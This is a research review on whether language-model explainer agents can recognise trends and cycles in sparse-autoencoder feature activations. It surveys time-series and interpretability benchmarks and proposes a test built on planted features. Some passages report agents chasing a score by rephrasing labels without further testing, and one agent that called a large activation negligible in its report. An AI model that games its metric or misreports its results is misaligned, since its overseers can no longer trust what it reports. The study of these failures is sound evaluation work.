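| Straight line through 0 | Slope 30% too steep | 0.09 | Pass |

All of these errors were calculated for this report. The score penalises mistakes in trends much less than mistakes in cycles, and code with a period 5% too long scores worse than code that ignores the cycle altogether. This is reasonable for testing whether code can replace a function, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the agent recognised the cycle.

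Dividing by the variance of *f* instead of its mean square would stop constant answers from passing. A separate score for the period, with a tolerance of perhaps 10%, would credit an approximate description. Agents can also estimate the period more accurately by measuring across many cycles and dividing by the number of cycles. If two peaks are 250 units apart with 25 cycles between them, misplacing each peak by half a unit changes the estimated period by at most 0.4%.

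### Choosing inputs or receiving them

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) separated the benefit of having data from the benefit of collecting it. The study gave GPT-4o three kinds of hidden system: short programs that turn a list into a number, rules that generate strings of symbols, and an equation from economics for how much someone values a collection of goods. None is periodic, so the results bear on agents in general rather than on detecting cycles.

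With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while a Bayesian program written for each task kept improving up to 100. When GPT-4o could add its own queries to ten random examples, it improved steadily. It did worse when the researchers gave it those queries and answers as finished data than when it ran the queries itself.

This is a reason not to assume that an explainer will find the pattern when given a complete sweep. But the replayed version also left out the analysis that GPT-4o had written between queries. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stating a hypothesis and checking it, which an explainer could also do with a finished sweep. The failures are consistent with this. The researchers attributed 16 of 20 poor answers on the economic equation to overlooking, where the model neglected the data or overgeneralised.

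The result seems to conflict with FIND, where running tests did not help GPT-4 identify concepts once it had seen examples. But the tasks are quite different, because identifying a curve always takes more than two points, while two related words may be enough to name a concept.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses a different test of what an agent has learned. The model first queries a hidden function and then predicts its outputs for new inputs. With a periodic function, a tester could choose new inputs close to the old ones, so that a slightly wrong period would affect the predictions only slightly.

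### Reading a curve as numbers or as a plot

A sweep produces an ordered list of activations, which has the same form as a time series. Tests on time series are therefore the closest available evidence on whether an explainer would recognise a trend or cycle in a tuning curve.

*TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 700 multiple-choice questions about artificial series, generated from 104 templates. GPT-4 and Gemini did much better on simple concepts than the open models of the time. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) reported that models do better when given a series as a plot than as text, and noted that Cai and colleagues had found the same.

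More recent work compares reading with calculating. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave the open model gpt-oss-120b either the raw numbers, a Python tool for querying them, or both. On a second benchmark of 2,000 questions, it answered these percentages correctly:

| Topic | Raw numbers | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 88 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
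| Seasonality | 56 | 63 | 72.5 |

Trends were much easier than repeating patterns under every condition. Python helped with both, but repeating patterns remained difficult, even though the model chose some form of frequency analysis for 84% of those questions when it had Python but not the raw numbers. Adding the raw numbers raised the score by another 9.5 points. An explainer should therefore probably see the tuning curve itself and be able to run calculations on it.

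One of the failures would be a serious problem for feature activations. When asked how the period of a square wave changes, the agent counted sign changes. It found none after about the halfway point and concluded that the wave had stopped, but a wave that stays above zero has no sign changes. SAE activations are never negative, so this method would find no cycle in any tuning curve unless the agent first subtracted the mean.

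On the TimeSeriesExam questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 65.3% with raw numbers, 70.4% with Python and 78.0% with both. Part of the gap arose because a length limit cut off 27% of the raw-number answers. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), which presents a language model built for time series, reports 78.6% on the same number of questions. That is only about four more correct answers, so specialised training and general tools currently seem about equally good here.

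Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier by naming the property to look for. In *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Seo, Son and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test, asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B to state each wave's period. They generated 200 noisy sine waves, 128 to 512 steps long, with periods between 8 and 64 steps, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true period. In another test, each series combined two to four waves, and the score was the share of periods the model found.

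| Input | One wave, % | Two to four waves, % |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with their positions | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| Numbers and a plot | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Numbers and a computed summary of the main frequencies | 95.5 | 91.9 |

The scores without the summary are very low. The test used only seven different periods, so a model that always answered "24" would have been right about 14% of the time.

Plots helped in the earlier studies but not here, perhaps because noticing that a curve repeats is easier than measuring how often. A third test by Seo and colleagues fits this explanation. The model had to say whether part of a wave had changed its rhythm, and it reported 11.5% of the changes when given numbers and 80.5% when given a plot. But every series in that test contained a change, so the plot may have made the model more likely to report a change whether or not there was one.

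Long or combined cycles may be harder still. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-2-7b had to continue strings such as 000100010001 and failed once the repeating block passed a certain length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can memorise periodic training data but do not generalise to unseen combinations of cycles. This is only indirect evidence about explainers, because continuing a pattern is a different task from describing it.

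### Rules for random numbers

Explainers can also report patterns that do not exist. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models the first five numbers of a series and asked them to state its rule in one sentence. Another model judged whether the rule fitted. For random series, saying that the numbers were random also counted as a success.

| Type of series | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
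|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising by equal steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rising by random steps | 7% | 66% | 56% | 44% | 4% |
| Random | 8% | 52% | 43% | 31% | 0% |

The series with random steps most resemble real tuning curves, which rarely rise evenly. "Each number is larger than the one before" is true of every such series, but the models often gave a more specific rule that did not fit. An explainer that made the same mistake might describe a feature whose activation roughly rises with temperature as "doubling every ten degrees".

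The request to "explain the regularity" probably made this worse, since it implies that there is one. The models that reason at length before answering (o3, o4-mini and Gemini) did much better than the other two, so newer explainers may make the mistake less often. An explainer's prompt should still allow the answer "no clear pattern", and the shuffled control described for counting tasks would show how often the explainer gives that answer.

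### Adding a fitting program

Seo and colleagues supplied a summary from a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that splits a series into waves of different frequencies. The summary stated the strongest period directly, for example "period ~= 32.3 steps", so the score of 95.5% shows only that the model could copy a period it was given. That is acceptable for labelling features, because a program can measure the curve and leave the explainer to connect the result to what the text is about.

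The few remaining errors may come from the program. A Fourier transform of 128 steps considers only waves that repeat a whole number of times in those steps. A wave with a period of 48 repeats 2.67 times, and the nearest option, three repeats, gives a period of 42.7, which is 11% too short. No other combination of length and period would fall outside the tolerance. If all lengths and periods were equally common, this combination would make up 4.8% of the samples, close to the model's actual error rate of 4.5%. The comparison is this report's own calculation, and the match could be a coincidence.

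The same limitation matters more for short sweeps. Over twelve months, the available periods are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2, so the program would also report the ten-month wave from the addition example as a yearly cycle. Fitting a cosine and a sine at many closely spaced periods avoids the fixed list of periods, but the data must still cover enough cycles. For a wave of period 10 with noise a tenth as large as its amplitude, a fit to all 257 whole numbers in FIND's range would typically find the period to within about 0.02%, compared with a few percent for a fit to ten consecutive numbers.

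*TS-Agent* (2025) similarly has a language model call analysis tools on the original series instead of reading it as text or an image. It matched or beat strong alternatives on TimeSeriesExam and another benchmark. Nobody appears to have run this kind of comparison on tuning curves. The tasks in *BEDTime* (2025) would suit such a comparison well, because they require models to recognise a correct description of a series, tell it from wrong ones and write their own.

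How the program presents its results also matters. In their main task, finding unusual stretches in a series, Seo and colleagues compared clearly organised frequency summaries with the same values in a plain list. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed stretches and false alarms. Qwen scored 68.3 without the values, 67.2 with the plain list and 74.0 with the organised version. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 75.8 to 66.2 with the plain list but reached 77.3 with the organised one. Gains from the summaries varied among newer models: GLM-4.6V improved by 6.2 points, slightly more than Qwen's 5.6, but GPT-5.1 improved by only 1.0.

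In a further control, Seo and colleagues gave Qwen frequency summaries from a different series. It scored 70.6, compared with 67.1 without a summary and 73.7 with the right one. About half of the improvement remained when the values were wrong, perhaps because the accompanying instructions drew attention to changes in rhythm. An explainer with a fitting program needs the same check. Given a tuning curve with a ten-year cycle and a fitted period of seven years, it should detect the conflict instead of writing "every seven years".

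## Explainer agents on real features

Unlike the functions in FIND, real features don't come with known answers, so an agent has to use its own experiments to judge whether its description is right. Researchers have built several such agents since late 2025. Researchers on three projects report better labels than a one-pass explainer writes, and those on a fourth found no improvement. None of the labels quoted below states a direction, a peak or a period along an ordered variable.

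### The loop

The agents differ in detail but share four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis from passages that activate the feature.
2. Write new sentences that should activate it, and others that should not.
3. Run the sentences through the model and read the activations.
4. Keep, revise or drop the hypothesis, then repeat.

This gives an agent an advantage on ordered features. For the invented feature whose activation rises from 0 at 1900 to 10 at 1999, an agent that starts from the strongest passages would probably first propose the label "the 1990s". A test sentence about 1994 would return 9.5, which fits the label, but a control sentence about 1930 would return 3.0 instead of 0. An explainer that sees only the strongest passages never gets that clue. The agent could still widen the label to "years" or dismiss the 3.0 as noise, and it will find the rise only if it tests more years.

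*SAGE* divides the steps among four copies of GPT-5 with different instructions. The explainer writes four hypotheses from the ten strongest passages, the designer writes test sentences, and the analyser reads the activations. The reviewer then accepts, rejects or revises a hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. For one feature of Qwen3-4b, the existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't" in the tests, so the agent narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

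### Gains over one-pass labels

The *SAGE* experiments covered ten features from each of four layers in three models, 120 features in all. The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-pass method, also with GPT-5. One measure, generative accuracy, has a model write sentences from the label alone and counts how many activate the feature at more than half the maximum in its ten strongest passages. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, a form of simulation score, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. (Both averages are calculated here from the published results for each layer.)

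Generative accuracy handles cycles better than detection does. For the invented feature that peaks at years ending in 5, the label "years" would pass half the time if the writer picked years evenly from the twentieth century, and "years ending in 5" would pass every time. Detection scores "years" higher. But under generative accuracy, "years ending in 5" would score at least as high as a full description of the wave, and "the 1990s" would score 100% for the rising feature. A label can score well by locating the strongest activations, even if it leaves out the rest of the curve.

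Predictive accuracy may miss trends altogether. It is a mean correlation, which suggests that the researchers calculated a correlation for each passage and then averaged them. If a passage mentions one year, predicting an activation of 3 or 10 on that token gives the same correlation, because correlation ignores scale. A trend consists of differences between passages, so a score calculated this way could not measure it.

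*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) focuses on features that are hard to interpret. Its agents also test their hypotheses on new sequences and revise them, and their prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher than that of existing methods. One agent worked out that a feature fires on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism, which had not been clear to the researchers. Parallelism is a relation between parts of a text, so agents can evidently do more than name a topic. But better predictions don't show that an agent has found a trend, since a more precise category would also improve them.

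*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests a system called InterpAgent on Gemma-2 models. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. The system then ranks the hypotheses using seven measures. One early label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the top label mentioned informal French, which the early label had left out.

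A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each one-pass label competed with up to four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. The French example shows that revision can help, but the win rates don't show that it helps on average, because the larger number of revised labels could explain them.

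The seven measures also offer little reason to report a trend. Most of them compare sentences that activate the feature with controls, and none checks whether activation follows an ordering. One of them, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between the two groups' mean activations by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If the controls mention no years, the explanation "years" gets a *d* of about 2.4 for the rising feature and "the 1990s" gets about 47 (an original calculation). *d* treats the wide variation in activations across a century as noise. An agent that follows this measure will therefore move from describing the trend to describing one end of it.

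### An agent that did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent in late 2025 to fix the failures of Delphi, the standard one-pass pipeline. They had checked Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma-2-2B features by hand and rejected 19. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were hard to read.

The agent could sample passages from different activation bands, write test sentences, steer the model, score its own drafts and save notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged all the automated labels. For comparison, interpretability experts wrote labels for the same 27 features using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. The scores below are percentages, and the embedding score is based on text similarity.

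| Labels from | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 1 |

The gap between the agent and Delphi is small for 27 features, and each wrote the best label for 13 of them. It is reasonable to conclude that the experiments brought no measurable benefit. They cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

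The agent's use of its tools is more informative than the averages. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times without further testing, for a gain of about 2%. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

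Two of the examples concern the calendar. The broad label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% and 99% on one feature, apparently for detection and fuzzing. The label would fit whether the feature responds equally to every month or peaks in July and fades towards January. Twelve sentences, one for each month, would show which is true, but an agent trying to raise its scores has almost nothing to gain by writing them, because one score can rise by at most five points and the other by one.

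The other example is an 89-word label that Delphi, not the agent, generated for a feature active in event announcements. It lists markers for days of the week and time ranges. The researchers summarise the pattern as "temporal information in formal event announcements". Their summary is much easier to read and probably describes the topic better. However, if the feature did activate more strongly for some days than others, the summary would have removed the only remaining hint of that. The long label wouldn't have described the pattern either, because it names days without showing how strongly each one activates the feature. Nobody has published a tuning curve for either feature, so there may be no order for a label to describe.

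### Agent, score or features

Parkhamchuk and Payne found three problems that may explain the agent's disappointing result. It forgot early findings in long runs, kept refining bad hypotheses, and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. It also ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger model might do better, as GPT-5 did in the *SAGE* experiments, although those used different features and scores.

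The evidence against the score is stronger. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and the "to" in "to date". The human label covers all of these and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The experts wrote their labels to meet the researchers' own criteria for a good explanation, so the labels can be expected to meet them. But a score that drops by almost 40 points when a label adds correct detail cannot reliably guide an agent. Part of the drop may come from the judge, since a small model could misapply a label with several conditions.

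The comparison by Paulo and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since human labels scored higher than the models' labels only on simulation. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not use a simulation score, so their experts' labels would not have scored higher for any information they contained about activation strength.

They also suggest that the features limit the scores, because many can't be described cleanly in one sentence. They tested this by grouping features according to the share of activation that falls on the single most common token. The best score by any method fell from 91.6% for the most concentrated features to 76.7% for the most spread out. They call this weak evidence, and it could be misleading for ordered features, which may look messy because their labels omit the variable that organises them. For example, the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fire on almost any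 word, so they would fall in the most spread-out group, although a short sentence can describe each one's curve.

The score looks like the first thing to fix if explainer agents are to detect order and cycles. The month feature was clean enough for a simple label to reach 95%, and the agent already had the tools to test each month separately. A score that counts trends would at least give the agent an incentive to run those tests.

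### What the agents test

None of the four systems' method descriptions includes an ordered sweep. The next table lists the kinds of test each one includes.

| System | Tests | Closest thing to a graded description |
|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | Single sentences, for and against each hypothesis | A ranking of word endings by activation |
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | Targeted experiments on new sequences | None in its summary of results |
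| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases | None among the case studies |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Positive and negative cases, matched pairs, attempts to break the hypothesis | None among the quoted labels |

Matched pairs come closest to a sweep. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's version, two sentences differ only in the element the hypothesis is about, so a pair could compare January with July. Two values can show that the month matters, but not whether activation rises steadily, peaks in July, or follows an irregular pattern.

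The instructions in *SAGE* steer the agent away from longer series. In the opening prompt, the agent is instructed to look for patterns common to several passages, much as in Delphi. When more evidence is needed, the reviewer can suggest two or three sentences per hypothesis, each three to ten words long, in up to three reviews. One hypothesis can therefore get at most nine extra tests this way, enough to cover the days of the week but not the months of the year.

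Even so, *SAGE* provides the best evidence that agents can describe degrees of activation. One of its labels, for a feature that fires on word fragments ending in "m", includes the ranking "UM ≥ OM > um > AM/IM". Another describes activation as strong on the whole word "terrestrial" and moderate on parts of it. The agent clearly read the activation values and used them in the label. But word endings have no natural order, so these rankings only list cases by strength. If the test sentences had covered the twelve months, the agent might have similarly written "strongest in July, falling to a minimum in January".

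A sweep would also fit easily into InterpAgent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando took a model trained on Python code, gave it prompts from 16 categories of syntax, such as import statements and comments, and plotted how strongly selected neurons responded to each category. If the categories were months, each row of the plot would be a tuning curve. The statistics would still need to change, because they compare one category at a time with all the others and don't account for which months are neighbours.

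### Room for a sweep in one request

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents in a set-up where each request could contain up to 64 texts and the number of requests had no fixed limit. The number of queries needed therefore doesn't explain why agents would avoid sweeps there. Sweeping the seven weekdays, twelve months and 24 hours takes 43 sentences, so all three sweeps would fit in a single request with room for 21 more. One request could instead put every month into five different carrier sentences.

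The agents used far less than this capacity. Over 600 investigations, they made 4,873 requests containing 49,407 texts, an average of about eight requests per investigation and ten texts per request.

The benchmark reverses the usual labelling task. An agent receives a concept, such as "cat" or "Portuguese", and searches 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that represents it best. It submits the feature's number instead of writing a label. The 17 concepts include languages, job postings, tax filing and weather forecasts, but none is an ordering or a cycle. The results therefore show how well agents experiment, but they don't show whether agents can describe a curve.

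The result consists of three scores. Rank compares the feature's prominence on relevant texts with that of a reference feature, activation measures how well it separates relevant texts from controls, and steering measures how far adding it pushes the model's output towards the concept. The table shows the reference features and five of the ten agents.

| Agent | Texts per investigation | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
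|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | – | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115.1 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.9 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The gap between the agents and the expert reference is probably somewhat overstated, because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts when selecting the reference features. This doesn't affect the comparison between agents. Kimi K3 came first but wrote about a third as many test texts as GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished seventh of ten, so writing more tests did not by itself lead to better choices.

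Some agents also misread good tests. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a "Portuguese" feature whose activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature about clinical symptoms and chose one that reached 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, which it treated as negligible in its report. These errors are of the same kind as GPT-4's misplaced drop in FIND. A complete sweep would not prevent them, because an explainer that overlooks one large number among three could easily overlook a peak among twelve.

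One experiment did resemble a sweep. To test whether a Portuguese feature responds to isolated words or to connected Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol extended a short thank-you phrase into a full sentence, and the activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. The agent did this without instructions to vary length, which suggests that current agents can change an input in steps when the question requires it.

### Answers an agent may already know

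Weekday rings may be a poor test for explainer agents because researchers have already described them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain this problem with known results in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They studied circuits, groups of model components that carry out a task together. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 had to work out what each component does in six published circuits, and a judge model compared its answers with the published ones.

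The agent performed about as well as a one-pass system with a fixed set of experimental results, even though it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. But Claude could already give at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the best-known circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual components and their roles, although it had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another circuit, it could guess something close to the published mechanism.

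Weekdays are even easier to guess. An agent may have read about the rings during training, or may infer a circle from knowing that weekdays repeat. Even a correct label, such as "days of the week, arranged in a circle", therefore doesn't show whether the agent can detect a cycle.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled copy of themselves:

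$$\text{shown result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once *α* passed 0.7, so the systems relied on the data to some extent. At lower values, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the systems were using memory or that they could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

The same ambiguity would arise with a tuning curve. If the shuffled copy is unrelated to the original, the mixture's correlation with the original is

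$$r = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}}$$

This is 0.71 at *α* = 0.5 and 0.39 at *α* = 0.7 (an original calculation). An explainer that still reports a rise at 0.5 may be reading the curve correctly. The full shuffle (*α* = 1) suggested for counting tasks is a cleaner control.

Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published description of the weekday ring may have the same problem. An agent that reported seven separate states in calendar order would be marked down if the answer key were "continuous circle", although the later experiments by Gupta and colleagues support the agent's answer.

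Haklay and colleagues propose checking groups of components against the model's behaviour instead. They swap the weights of two components and measure how much the output changes, since components with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. In four of five tasks, groupings that did well on this test also tended to match the published ones. A similar check might work for a ring of features. If the model treats neighbouring days as similar, exchanging the activations of the Monday and Tuesday features should change the output less than exchanging those of Monday and Thursday. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would provide evidence about order without relying on a published answer.

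### A test with planted features

A direct test needs features whose curves are known in advance and do not appear in any paper. The design below is original. A program searches ordinary passages for a year, a temperature or a page number and uses a chosen curve to convert it to an activation. It then multiplies each activation by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate the effect of surrounding words on real features. The result looks like any other feature to an explainer.

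Two hundred such features would be enough, 40 for each of five shapes: flat, steadily rising or falling, single peak, repeating wave, and irregular. The same explainer would label every feature from four kinds of input, each containing 40 texts and their activations.

| Input | The 40 texts |
|---|---|
| Top examples | The strongest passages |
| Quantile samples | Four passages from each tenth of the activation range |
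| Sweep | One sentence with 20 consecutive values and 20 spread over the whole range |
| Free experiments | Five of the strongest passages, then 35 sentences that the explainer writes itself |

The free condition starts with examples because GPT-4 did much better in FIND when it was given some. The explainer writes each label twice, under different instructions. Under one set, it describes what the examples have in common. Under the other, it also says whether activation depends on a position, a direction or a cycle, and it may answer "no clear pattern".

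A second model then predicts the curve's shape, along with its direction, peak or period, from the label alone. A peak counts as correct if it is off by at most 10% of the range, and a period if it is off by at most 10% of its true length. Any pattern reported for a flat or irregular feature counts as a false alarm. With 40 features per shape, a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% would be nearly three times its standard error. The full design needs 1,600 labels, which would cost $2,720 even at $1.70 each, the most that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost per feature.

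The pattern of successes would locate the problem:

| Result | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| The sweep works, but quantile samples fail | The passages don't show the curve clearly enough |
| The sweep works only with the question about position and cycles | The usual instructions |
| The sweep works, but free experiments fail | The agent's choice of sentences |
| The sweep fails with both sets of instructions | The explainer's ability to read a curve |

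Rings that span several features need a separate version of the test. The program creates families of seven features, each with a peak on one weekday and weaker activation on the two neighbouring days. Half of the families define neighbours by calendar order, and half by a random order, such as Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Thursday. The explainer either labels the features one at a time or sees all seven sweeps together. If it reports calendar order for a scrambled family, it is relying on prior knowledge of the week. If it recovers the scrambled order, it must have used the activations, since a random guess has only a 1 in 360 chance of being right.
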